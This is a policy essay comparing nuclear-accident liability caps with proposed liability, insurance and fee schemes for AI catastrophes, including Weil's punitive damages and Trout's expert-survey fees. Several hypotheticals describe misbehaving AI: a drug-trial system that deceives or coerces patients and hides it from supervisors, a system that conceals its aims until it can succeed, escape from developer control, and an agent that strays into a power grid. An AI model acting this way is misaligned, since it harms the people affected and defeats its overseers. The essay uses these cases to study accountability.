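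Cancer raises a further difficulty, since nobody can tell which cases the accident caused. Suppose 40,000 people in a region would have developed cancer anyway and a release of radiation adds 500 more. Each patient then has about a 1.2% chance of being one of the 500, so none could prove a case in the ordinary way. A court could instead award every patient 1.2% of the usual damages. Hurd discusses a Washington case that gives this approach some support. The court held a medical provider liable for reducing a patient's chance of survival, although the patient would probably have died anyway. She thinks Fletcher's theory explains the decision better than its rivals do, but she takes this as a sign that the court got it wrong.

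### "Everyone gets the electricity"

A common defence of the cap is that the neighbours use electricity too, so they have already received something in return for the risk.

The people at risk have received very little from the cap. On the earlier assumptions, it saves about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save about $1, even if all of its power came from reactors and the company passed on the whole saving. Customers 500 miles away would save the same amount. After a $100 billion accident, the family with the $400,000 house would be about $335,000 short of full compensation.

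The argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because if everyone gains from nuclear power, everyone should help pay when it goes wrong. That favors a state guarantee or a charge on all electricity customers. It does not justify putting the loss on only those beneficiaries who live downwind.

Small benefits to many people may not outweigh the ruin of a few. Cost-benefit arguments put harms and benefits on the same scale. In *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, Keating objects that both morality and law treat the duty not to harm people as stronger than the duty to benefit them. On that view, a company that destroys someone's home cannot make up for it with the cheap power it supplied beforehand.

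### Consent through Congress

Another defence is that an elected legislature accepted the risk on everyone's behalf. Congress passed the Act in 1957 and has renewed it repeatedly, and people who live near nuclear plants can vote in congressional elections and campaign against the cap.

This is a good argument for letting Congress decide whether the country should have nuclear power, but it is less convincing about who should pay. A legislature may vote to build a road through somebody's farm, but the Fifth Amendment still requires it to pay the farmer, even though the farmer had a vote too. People who live near reactors are a small minority, so a majority can easily vote itself a benefit at their expense.

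A better version of the argument is that in 1957 nobody knew where most of the reactors would stand. Congress could not have been singling out any town, and perhaps everyone had reason to accept the same small risk. But people in that position would also have compared the cap with a guarantee, which would cost each household a little over $600 after a $100 billion accident and nothing if there were no accident. Most would surely accept that bill rather than risk losing most of their home's value. The argument is also weaker for the extension of the Act to 2065, because by then Congress knew where the existing plants were.

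Some of the people at risk could not have consented through Congress. Children cannot vote, and neither can people not yet born, who might inherit contaminated land. The Act also covers damage in other countries from an accident in the United States. The Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan stands on the shore of Lake Erie, and the people on the Canadian side have never been able to vote for members of Congress.

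## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe under present law and pending bills

No country appears to have given AI developers a liability cap or an indemnity like the ones reactor owners have. Under present law, if an AI system caused $100 billion in damage, the company that built it could in principle owe all of it. But the victims would have no guaranteed fund to draw on, and many would struggle to show that anyone was liable.

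The closest thing to a cap is in European product law. Since 1985, an EU directive has let member states cap a manufacturer's liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, provided the cap is at least €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. A revised directive removes this option for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It also treats software, including AI, as a product, so anyone injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving carelessness.

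The American administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is surest when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not make them liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push opens blame game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does damage, or how careful its developer has to be.

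### Victims who never used the product

Suppose a business tells an AI agent to test its computer network for weaknesses, and the agent strays into a power company's systems and blacks out a town for a week. A woman in the town who has never used an AI product loses her father when his oxygen machine stops, and the food in her restaurant's freezers spoils.

An injured person who is not the developer's customer has not accepted the terms that usually limit customers' damages or send their disputes to private arbitration. But to win a negligence claim, she must still prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused her loss. Courts have not settled what careful training of a model involves, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

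The developer can also argue that someone else is liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model maker, the cloud company, the firm that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task as possible defendants. A California law, AB 316, stops any of them from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. According to a summary by Humanoid Liability, they can still argue that they took ordinary care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

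Some victims would have no claim even against a careless developer. If a bookshop next door to the restaurant lost a week's sales but no property, it would probably recover nothing, because American courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss. This matters for AI because a large cyberattack might do most of its damage by stopping business. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts allow such claims when a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. It also proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product law, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, without anyone identifying the exact fault.

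Product liability might suit the woman better, because she could focus on the model's faults instead of the company's conduct. But the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, notes that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed against Character.AI and Google over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product law to AI. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question.

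That boy was a user. In December 2025 the estate of a bystander, Suzanne Adams of Connecticut, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Her death had an unusually clear link to a particular user and product, whereas people hurt by a synthetic disease or a failing power grid might not even know which model was involved.

The woman could also argue that building such a system is abnormally dangerous, which would make the developer strictly liable. Under the Restatement's test, the activity must remain highly risky despite reasonable care and must not be in common use. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises a question close to the first condition when he asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these cases if care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. Whether the activity is in common use depends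 on how a court describes it, because using AI is extremely common but only a few companies train the most powerful models.

Developers are harder to hold liable when the harm involves a deliberate crime. If a terrorist uses a model to help design a pathogen, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, and courts sometimes accept this argument when the crime was not foreseeable. If an AI agent causes the harm on its own, there may be no criminal to pursue. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to the law to close such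 gaps.

Even if all the victims won, they might not collect in full. If the blackout did $100 billion of damage and the developer could raise $40 billion, they would recover 40% on average, after a long bankruptcy. A developer's market value before the accident is a poor guide to what it could raise afterwards, because much of that value consists of expected sales, which a catastrophe might end within days. Unlike TEPCO, a developer might not have decades of earnings to pay from, because its customers can switch to a rival.

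### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance would add little at present. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest of these to a company's general liability policy, the policy will not cover injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. Another insurer, W. R. Berkley, drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. These exclusions may hurt victims most when they apply to businesses that use AI. The business that deployed the agent in the blackout may be the easiest defendant to prove careless, but its policy might now pay nothing.

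Developers can still buy some insurance, though no general American law requires them to. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million that every large American reactor site must carry, and it would cover 0.3% of the losses from the blackout.

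Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI. They can price the mistakes of one company's chatbot, and specialist firms now sell policies for this, but if thousands of businesses run the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week. A reactor accident could also produce many claims at once, though its damage is mostly confined to one region.

The woman is better off than a reactor's neighbour in one respect. Home insurance has no universal exclusion for AI, as it does for nuclear accidents, so her own policy would probably pay if the blackout caused a fire in her house. Cyber insurance is less dependable, because many policies exclude failures of the power grid or attacks by foreign states.

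### Bills that would make developers pay more

None of the main American proposals of 2025 and 2026 would cap damages at a fixed amount. They differ mostly in who could make a claim and what the claimant would have to prove.

| Proposal | When it would apply | What would happen to a victim's claim against the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | an AI agent causes harm | easier: reasonable care would be no defence | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
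| Hawley–Murphy bill | an AI agent hacks somebody | easier, if the developer set no reasonable limits | announced in the Senate, September 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or major disruption of infrastructure | easier: no need to prove fault or a defect | template for legislators, July 2026 |
| RISE Act | a professional's use of AI leads to an error | barred, if the developer meets disclosure rules | introduced in the Senate, June 2025; not enacted |
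| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | barred, unless the developer was reckless or acted on purpose | state bill, 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | the most advanced models | unclear | no text published by mid-September 2026 |

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under the draft, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so the woman in the blackout would not need the company's training records to prove carelessness. She would still have to prove that the agent caused the blackout.

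The Senate bill is narrower because it is aimed at hacking, so it would help after the blackout but not after a pandemic. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 30 September as part of a push that, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, would expose the makers and users of advanced models to civil and criminal liability. As Stanciuc describes it, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is a negligence standard. The criminal penalties could matter more than the damages, because the threat of prison may still deter executives whose company could not pay for a catastrophe.

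An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Individuals, groups of victims and state attorneys general could sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the bookshop might have a claim.

The most detailed proposal on AI catastrophes is the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It compares developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to blasting and storing explosives. The proposal would cover models that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and were trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This fixed threshold may become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

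If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company would have to recover the others' shares. This helps victims when the firm most at fault cannot pay but another can. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. Developers of open models would find this hard to accept because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

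The rule resembles nuclear channelling because it places strict liability only on the developer. Cloud companies, businesses that deploy the model and its users would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to shift the liability to them. The nuclear conventions let victims sue only the operator, but the bill does not affect other claims, so a victim could presumably still sue a careless business for negligence.

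Under the bill's threshold, if a model's failure killed 100 people, their families could claim without proving fault. If it killed 99 and did little other damage, the families would have to rely on present law, even though the victims had faced the same danger. American nuclear law draws a similar line, waiving the companies' defences only for the most serious accidents. The bill softens its threshold by adding up harm over any 12-month period, so many smaller incidents could together reach it.

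A strict liability rule would move the risk of AI from society to the companies only up to the value of those companies, though it is often presented as simply moving the risk, as in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's summary includes no cap on liability, but its main provisions also don't include compulsory insurance or a common fund. It would be much clearer than it is now that the $40 billion developer owed $100 billion, but the developer would still pay only $40 billion.

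### Bills that would make developers pay less

Some legislators would give developers immunity from some lawsuits if they disclose their practices or submit to outside audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this the "carrot" approach. The argument is that companies hide problems when disclosing them would help people sue. If regulators learn about a danger earlier, there may be fewer victims, but those who are still harmed would lose some of their rights to sue.

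Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other learned professional makes an error while using their product. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents explaining how the model works and where it tends to fail. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would override state-law claims over such errors, except those involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use.

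This is a reasonable division of responsibility for everyday mistakes, since a doctor can check an AI's diagnosis and carries insurance. It works less well for a disaster. Suppose an engineer relies on a faulty AI calculation and a dam fails, causing $5 billion of damage downstream. Residents could sue the engineer, who might have a few million dollars of insurance, but the Act could prevent them from suing the developer, which might be able to pay them all.

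Illinois's SB 3444 would exempt a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic "critical harms" if it had published its safety plans and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

The Illinois bill would be harsher on victims than a nuclear cap. American victims of a reactor accident that does $20 billion of damage can collect $16.3 billion, but victims of an equally damaging AI accident would collect nothing from a developer that had published the required documents and was merely careless. The protection would also apply only to larger accidents, so a careless developer might owe $900 million for a $900 million accident and nothing for one that did $1.1 billion of damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill has almost the same threshold but the opposite effect.

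The Fulcrum describes a broader exemption in a federal policy framework, under which developers would not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's testimony, and it would cover some of the worst possible cases. If a terrorist used an AI tool to engineer a pathogen and released it, the victims' families could sue the terrorist but not the developer.

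### Federal duties and state law

Other proposals would put new duties on developers while overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Companies would have to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

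The bill's effect on victims depends on whether they could sue a company for breaching the federal duty or only the government could enforce it, and on how much state law the bill would override. The reported terms leave both points open. Most tort law is state law, so if the bill overrode ordinary negligence and product claims without creating a federal right to sue, victims would have less legal recourse than they have now. The Price-Anderson Act avoided this by leaving state tort law as the basis for claims and adding money to pay them.

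The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan released in June with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and pass outside audits, or face civil penalties. Such penalties normally go to the government rather than to the injured. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) points to a clause in it that may preserve many general state laws.

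### Anthropic's $1 billion threshold

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the bill's $1 billion threshold as a test for when the government may stop a model's release, so it is not a liability cap. The model would have to be capable of causing at least $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

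Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would test the models. If they found such a danger, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend it.

This threshold would not limit what anyone could claim in damages. A developer could sell a model that seemed likely to do $900 million of damage, but could still be sued for the full amount if the damage happened. The threshold makes liability more important, because the prospect of being sued would be one of the few restraints on developers for any danger below it.

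### The government as insurer of last resort

In an interview published in November 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the federal government would become the insurer of last resort for AI, as it had for nuclear power. Altman thought it would, because the government takes on that role for anything that gets big enough, as financial crises have shown. But he did not expect it to write insurance policies as it does for nuclear power. Cowen worried that the government might become the insurer of *first* resort, and Altman said he didn't want that either.

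Altman's remark to Cowen drew attention because of an unrelated one. On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for financing AI chips, and she soon withdrew the word. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said the conversation with Cowen had been about disasters, such as a criminal using AI to attack critical infrastructure, which could do harm on a scale only a government could deal with. He added that he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies.

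The government would probably step in after an AI catastrophe, whether or not it had promised to, because doing nothing would be very hard. But if it acts as insurer of last resort without writing policies, it collects no premiums and inspects no developers, and nobody knows in advance what it will pay. Victims would have even less to rely on than people living near a reactor, because Congress has promised to consider further relief after a nuclear accident. Investors might already be treating the expected help as free insurance.

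How much the developer would benefit from that insurance would depend on what the government did after paying the victims. The government could take over their claims and sue the company for the money, as an ordinary insurer would. If it did so after the $100 billion blackout, and the developer could raise $40 billion, taxpayers would pay the other $60 billion. If the government decided that the company was too important to bankrupt, taxpayers might pay the full $100 billion.

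## Nuclear-style liability schemes designed for AI

If taxpayers will probably end up paying for an AI catastrophe, a government could at least decide in advance who pays first and charge developers for the rest. Several researchers have designed schemes to do this, either by copying nuclear law or by rejecting it.

### A cap above what developers could pay

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes the scheme closest to the nuclear model. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Because it includes near misses, the scheme is broader than the American nuclear rule, under which companies waive their defences only after a serious release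 of radioactive material. Someone who suffered $50,000 of harm could claim without proving fault if the same failure could easily have blacked out a whole region.

The developer would be strictly liable, and its only defence would be that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Nobody else would be liable, so the woman in the blackout could not sue the business that deployed the agent. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to buy insurance.

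Trout argues that a cap need not make companies careless, because a cap well above a company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, puts more money at stake than unlimited liability alone. Insurance also counters over-optimism. The developers who move fastest may be the ones who most underestimate the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Premiums make these developers pay for the risk as estimated by a more cautious company, the insurer.

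But only the insurance increases what victims can collect. Suppose a developer can raise $40 billion and must also carry $20 billion of insurance. Victims of the $100 billion blackout could collect $60 billion, whether the law capped the developer's liability at $60 billion or left it unlimited. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. But an insurer's exposure depends on the size of the policy, and a law can limit the compulsory policy without limiting what the developer owes, as Germany and Switzerland do for reactors.

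A single cap would also affect companies differently. In a later paper, Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and each had a market value above $1 trillion in 2025. A $200 billion cap might be far more than a start-up could pay but well below what Alphabet could. If Alphabet caused damage above the cap, its victims would collect less than they could without one, as would the neighbours of a rich reactor owner.

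### Would a higher cap make anyone more careful?

The $200 billion figure is Trout's own example. He claims that a much higher cap would probably not make developers take more care, and would only reduce their activity. He reasons that beyond some point, more liability does not increase spending on safety against rare catastrophes, but he gives no evidence for where that point lies.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution would halve it. With a $200 billion cap, the precaution saves the developer $100 million a year in expected damages. With a $1 trillion cap, it saves $500 million, provided the developer or its insurer could pay. If the precaution costs $300 million a year, only the higher cap makes it worth buying. So the claim holds only if few useful precautions cost between $100 million and $500 million a year.

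One obvious, expensive precaution is to hold back a finished model for six months while researchers learn how to test it. If this delay counts as less activity rather than more care, it is hard to see why less activity is a drawback, since Shavell's case for strict liability was that it reduces activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully.

Trout's better argument for keeping premiums affordable is that advanced AI may benefit many people who never pay the developer. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) answers a similar argument from other scholars. If some kinds of AI development benefit everyone, it argues, the government can pay for them with grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing developers from the cost of accidents is a poorly targeted subsidy, worth most to whoever builds the most dangerous models. Fletcher took much the same view, which is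 stronger than Trout's.

### Charging developers for the state's promise

Trout proposes that the government openly become the insurer of last resort for losses larger than any private insurer would cover. Developers would have to join and pay a fee based on their own risk. If a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, its developer would pay $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would save it $500 million a year. The old federal fee for reactors did not reward operators for reducing risk in this way.

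Nobody knows the true probability, so the government would survey experts. They would include the developers themselves, who know most about their own systems and have the most to gain from a low answer. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It works like this:

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is above or below 1 in 10,000.
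2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
3. The organisers compare the answers with the predictions. Suppose 30% say "above", but the experts had predicted only 20% on average. Everyone who said "above" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Everyone who said "below" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.
4. The organisers add a score for the accuracy of each expert's predictions, and pay the experts according to their totals.

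The method rewards experts for giving answers that are more common than the group predicted. This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect "above" to be more common than the group predicts, and so will expect to score better by giving that answer. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which is essential here because the only sure way to learn it is for the catastrophe to happen.

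In this example, a developer who believes the risk is high but answers "below" loses 0.54 points. Whether that deters lying depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose 50 experts instead give numerical estimates of the chance of a $1 trillion loss, and the government bases the fee on the average. A developer who says 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 lowers the average by about 2 in a million and saves about $2 million a year. A point would have to be worth almost $4 million to make the lie unprofitable. The government could reduce the temptation by using the median estimate, or by ignoring what developers say about their own models.

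Collusion is harder to prevent, because the method relies on the other experts answering honestly. All developers want low fees, and they employ or fund many of the people who know enough to take part. If enough experts agreed to say "below" and to predict that others would too, the scores would not reveal the collusion. Even without collusion, the experts could be wrong.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching system called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the result. If five developers give $1 million each, the project receives $25 million, of which the fund supplies $20 million. If one developer gives the whole $5 million, the fund adds nothing. This favours research that would help every developer but that none would pay for alone. However, money spent on research would not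 be available to compensate victims, whose payments would depend on the government's ability to borrow.

### Punishing a near miss

Weil would use the courts instead. After a catastrophe, a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer, or there might be no working courts to hear it. He would therefore make developers pay punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) for the danger when a smaller accident reveals it.

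His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The developer was lucky that the system's misbehavior came to light through such limited harm. If a jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, and each patient would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

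An award equal to the expected loss is too small if the warning event was not certain to happen. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $1 billion. If a warning event happens only 1 time in 100, a $1 billion award would give the developer an expected cost of $10 million. The award must be $100 billion for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out Weil's formula for a plaintiff's award:

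S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the total harm that the developer could have expected to cause in smaller, compensable accidents. Suppose the warning event does $50 million of harm to one plaintiff. If the event had a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the expected harm was $500,000, so C_P / C_T is 100 and the award is $100 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done, which makes the ratio 1 and reduces the award to $1 billion. The drug-trial example has the same weakness.

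The E terms measure how much precautions against the plaintiff's harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they reduce catastrophic risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the same measure averaged over all compensable harm. Without this adjustment, a developer might fix small, embarrassing failures and leave the large danger in place. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and so argues that courts should weight the E terms heavily.

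Even with the larger award, a developer can't pay more than it has. The table shows what happens to a developer that can raise $40 billion.

| Chance of a warning event | Award needed | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $400 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $40 million |

The damages therefore deter least when a system is least likely to give a warning. A system that could hide its aims until it was able to succeed would be unlikely to give one, and it would also be unusually dangerous.

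### Fees before or damages after

The argument for Trout's fee over punitive damages is that it uses more of people's private information and shows developers more clearly which dangers to reduce. Weil had compared AI with carbon a few months earlier on the AXRP podcast, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He supports carbon taxes because every tonne does the same damage and anyone can measure it. But two AI models of the same size may differ enormously in how dangerous they are, and he doubts that anyone can measure this before release. A jury, by contrast, decides after something has gone wrong, when it knows more.

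The jury may not know much more than the surveyed experts. Under Weil's rules, evaluators must not treat the smaller accident as evidence that a catastrophe was more likely, since the developer could not have known the accident would happen. They can use it only to choose which dangers to examine. So the jury has to estimate the same probability as the surveyed experts, after hearing from experts paid by each side.

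Weil told AXRP that juries need not be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. This is true only of companies that can pay even the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $40 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion. A developer that can raise at most $40 billion will pay either $10 billion or $40 billion, which averages $25 billion.

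He concedes that the damages work poorly if developers are confident that no warning will come, and that other policies would then be needed. He adds that the damages can work even if no warning comes, because developers who expect one may take enough care to avoid both the warning and the catastrophe.

The law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to loss would be constitutional, and the ratio in the example above is 2,000 to 1. Weil expects courts to resist such a change. He thinks a statute might succeed because it would give companies fair warning, but that is uncertain.

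A fee can be charged without an accident or a jury, so it is probably the better tool for dangers that give no warning. Damages would still be useful against a developer who had misled the experts. Weil himself would add compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could not release the model unless it found affordable cover or persuaded investors to put up enough money. It would therefore pay for the risk in advance, much as it would under Trout's fee.

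### Catastrophe bonds and compulsory cover

Private investors could supply some of the money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors interest every year. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the money would go towards the losses. Otherwise the investors would eventually get it back.

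The money would exist before the accident, unlike the retrospective premiums that reactor owners pay over several years. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand 10% to 14% in return, so developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support bonds of about $350 million to $500 million, enough to cover at most 0.5% of the $100 billion blackout. Covering all of it at the same rates would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

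The interest rate on each developer's bonds would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. This would give the developer a reason to improve, if the index measures the right things. The bonds would also need a clear trigger for payment. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not be a real catastrophe. A trigger based on losses across the industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but it would make careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. Investors would also have a reason to hesitate, because a disaster that wiped out their bonds would probably cause AI shares to crash too.

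In a later paper, Trout argues that a broad insurance requirement with small policies would do little to make developers safer, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would "insure" themselves through subsidiaries that cover only their parent. He would instead require a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more in cover for named catastrophes, and would ban them from using those subsidiaries to provide it.

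Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. He expects them to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers share the risk if the developers did not. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he is not a neutral judge of compulsory insurance.

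His evidence on whether insurers can price such risks is mixed. They seem to manage when they know that a danger exists but not when they overlook it, and AI has dangers of both kinds. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, which later proved closer to the record than the government's estimate of once in 20,000. But before September 2001, insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

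### Federal backstops for AI, terrorism and rockets

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes a government-backed system modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, with its own pricing model and oversight. Its examples include hospital software, self-driving cars and more general dangers. For harms like these, the main difficulty is that insurers lack data, and the government lacks it too. Price-Anderson was instead meant for the risk that one accident could cost more than all insurers together would cover. *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (Henson, 2026) argues for specialised private insurance against injuries from algorithms, which seems a better fit for everyday harm.

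CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophes but not introducing it until there is better data. It draws on a July 2026 report by 37 authors, including insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under that report's design, private cover would pay about the first $500 million, and an industry-financed fund would add low tens of billions. The government would be the backstop for losses beyond both. CSIS describes Price-Anderson as having the same structure, but for large reactors the government has promised only to consider further relief. A federal guarantee for AI would therefore give victims more than American nuclear law does.

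The United States has run a backstop for terrorism insurance since 2002. Insurers must offer businesses cover. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, each insurer pays claims up to a deductible of 20% of its relevant premiums, and the government pays 80% of losses above that until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. In many cases, the government must recover the money through surcharges on later insurance premiums. A paper by 37 authors warns that the programme works as a subsidy and may make people less careful. The danger of carelessness would be greater for AI, because a developer's decisions affect whether its model causes a catastrophe, while a property owner does not cause a terrorist attack.

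One part of the terrorism programme could easily be copied for AI without protecting anyone from liability. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud company. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI, and report that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The results would show how much damage a catastrophe might do but not how likely it is, and setting a fee requires both.

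Under the American system for rocket launches, the launch company insures against the largest loss that regulators think has at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening, up to $500 million. The government may then pay up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, if Congress provides the money. Above that, the company is liable again. A similar rule for AI would leave developers' own money at stake in the very worst accidents, unlike a nuclear cap. But regulators can't calculate what an AI model might do in the way they can calculate where rocket debris might fall and how many people live there.

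### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A reactor accident is fairly easy to recognise because radiation escapes from a known place, but an AI catastrophe might be a cyberattack, an epidemic or thousands of small errors by the same software. Vague definitions lead to long disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed a claim of about $1.4 billion, including whether the attack counted as an act of war, and did not settle until January 2024. CSIS wants any AI law to specify the type of failure, the amount of loss and the official who decides. Trout's test of what "easily could have" happened would create even more room for dispute.

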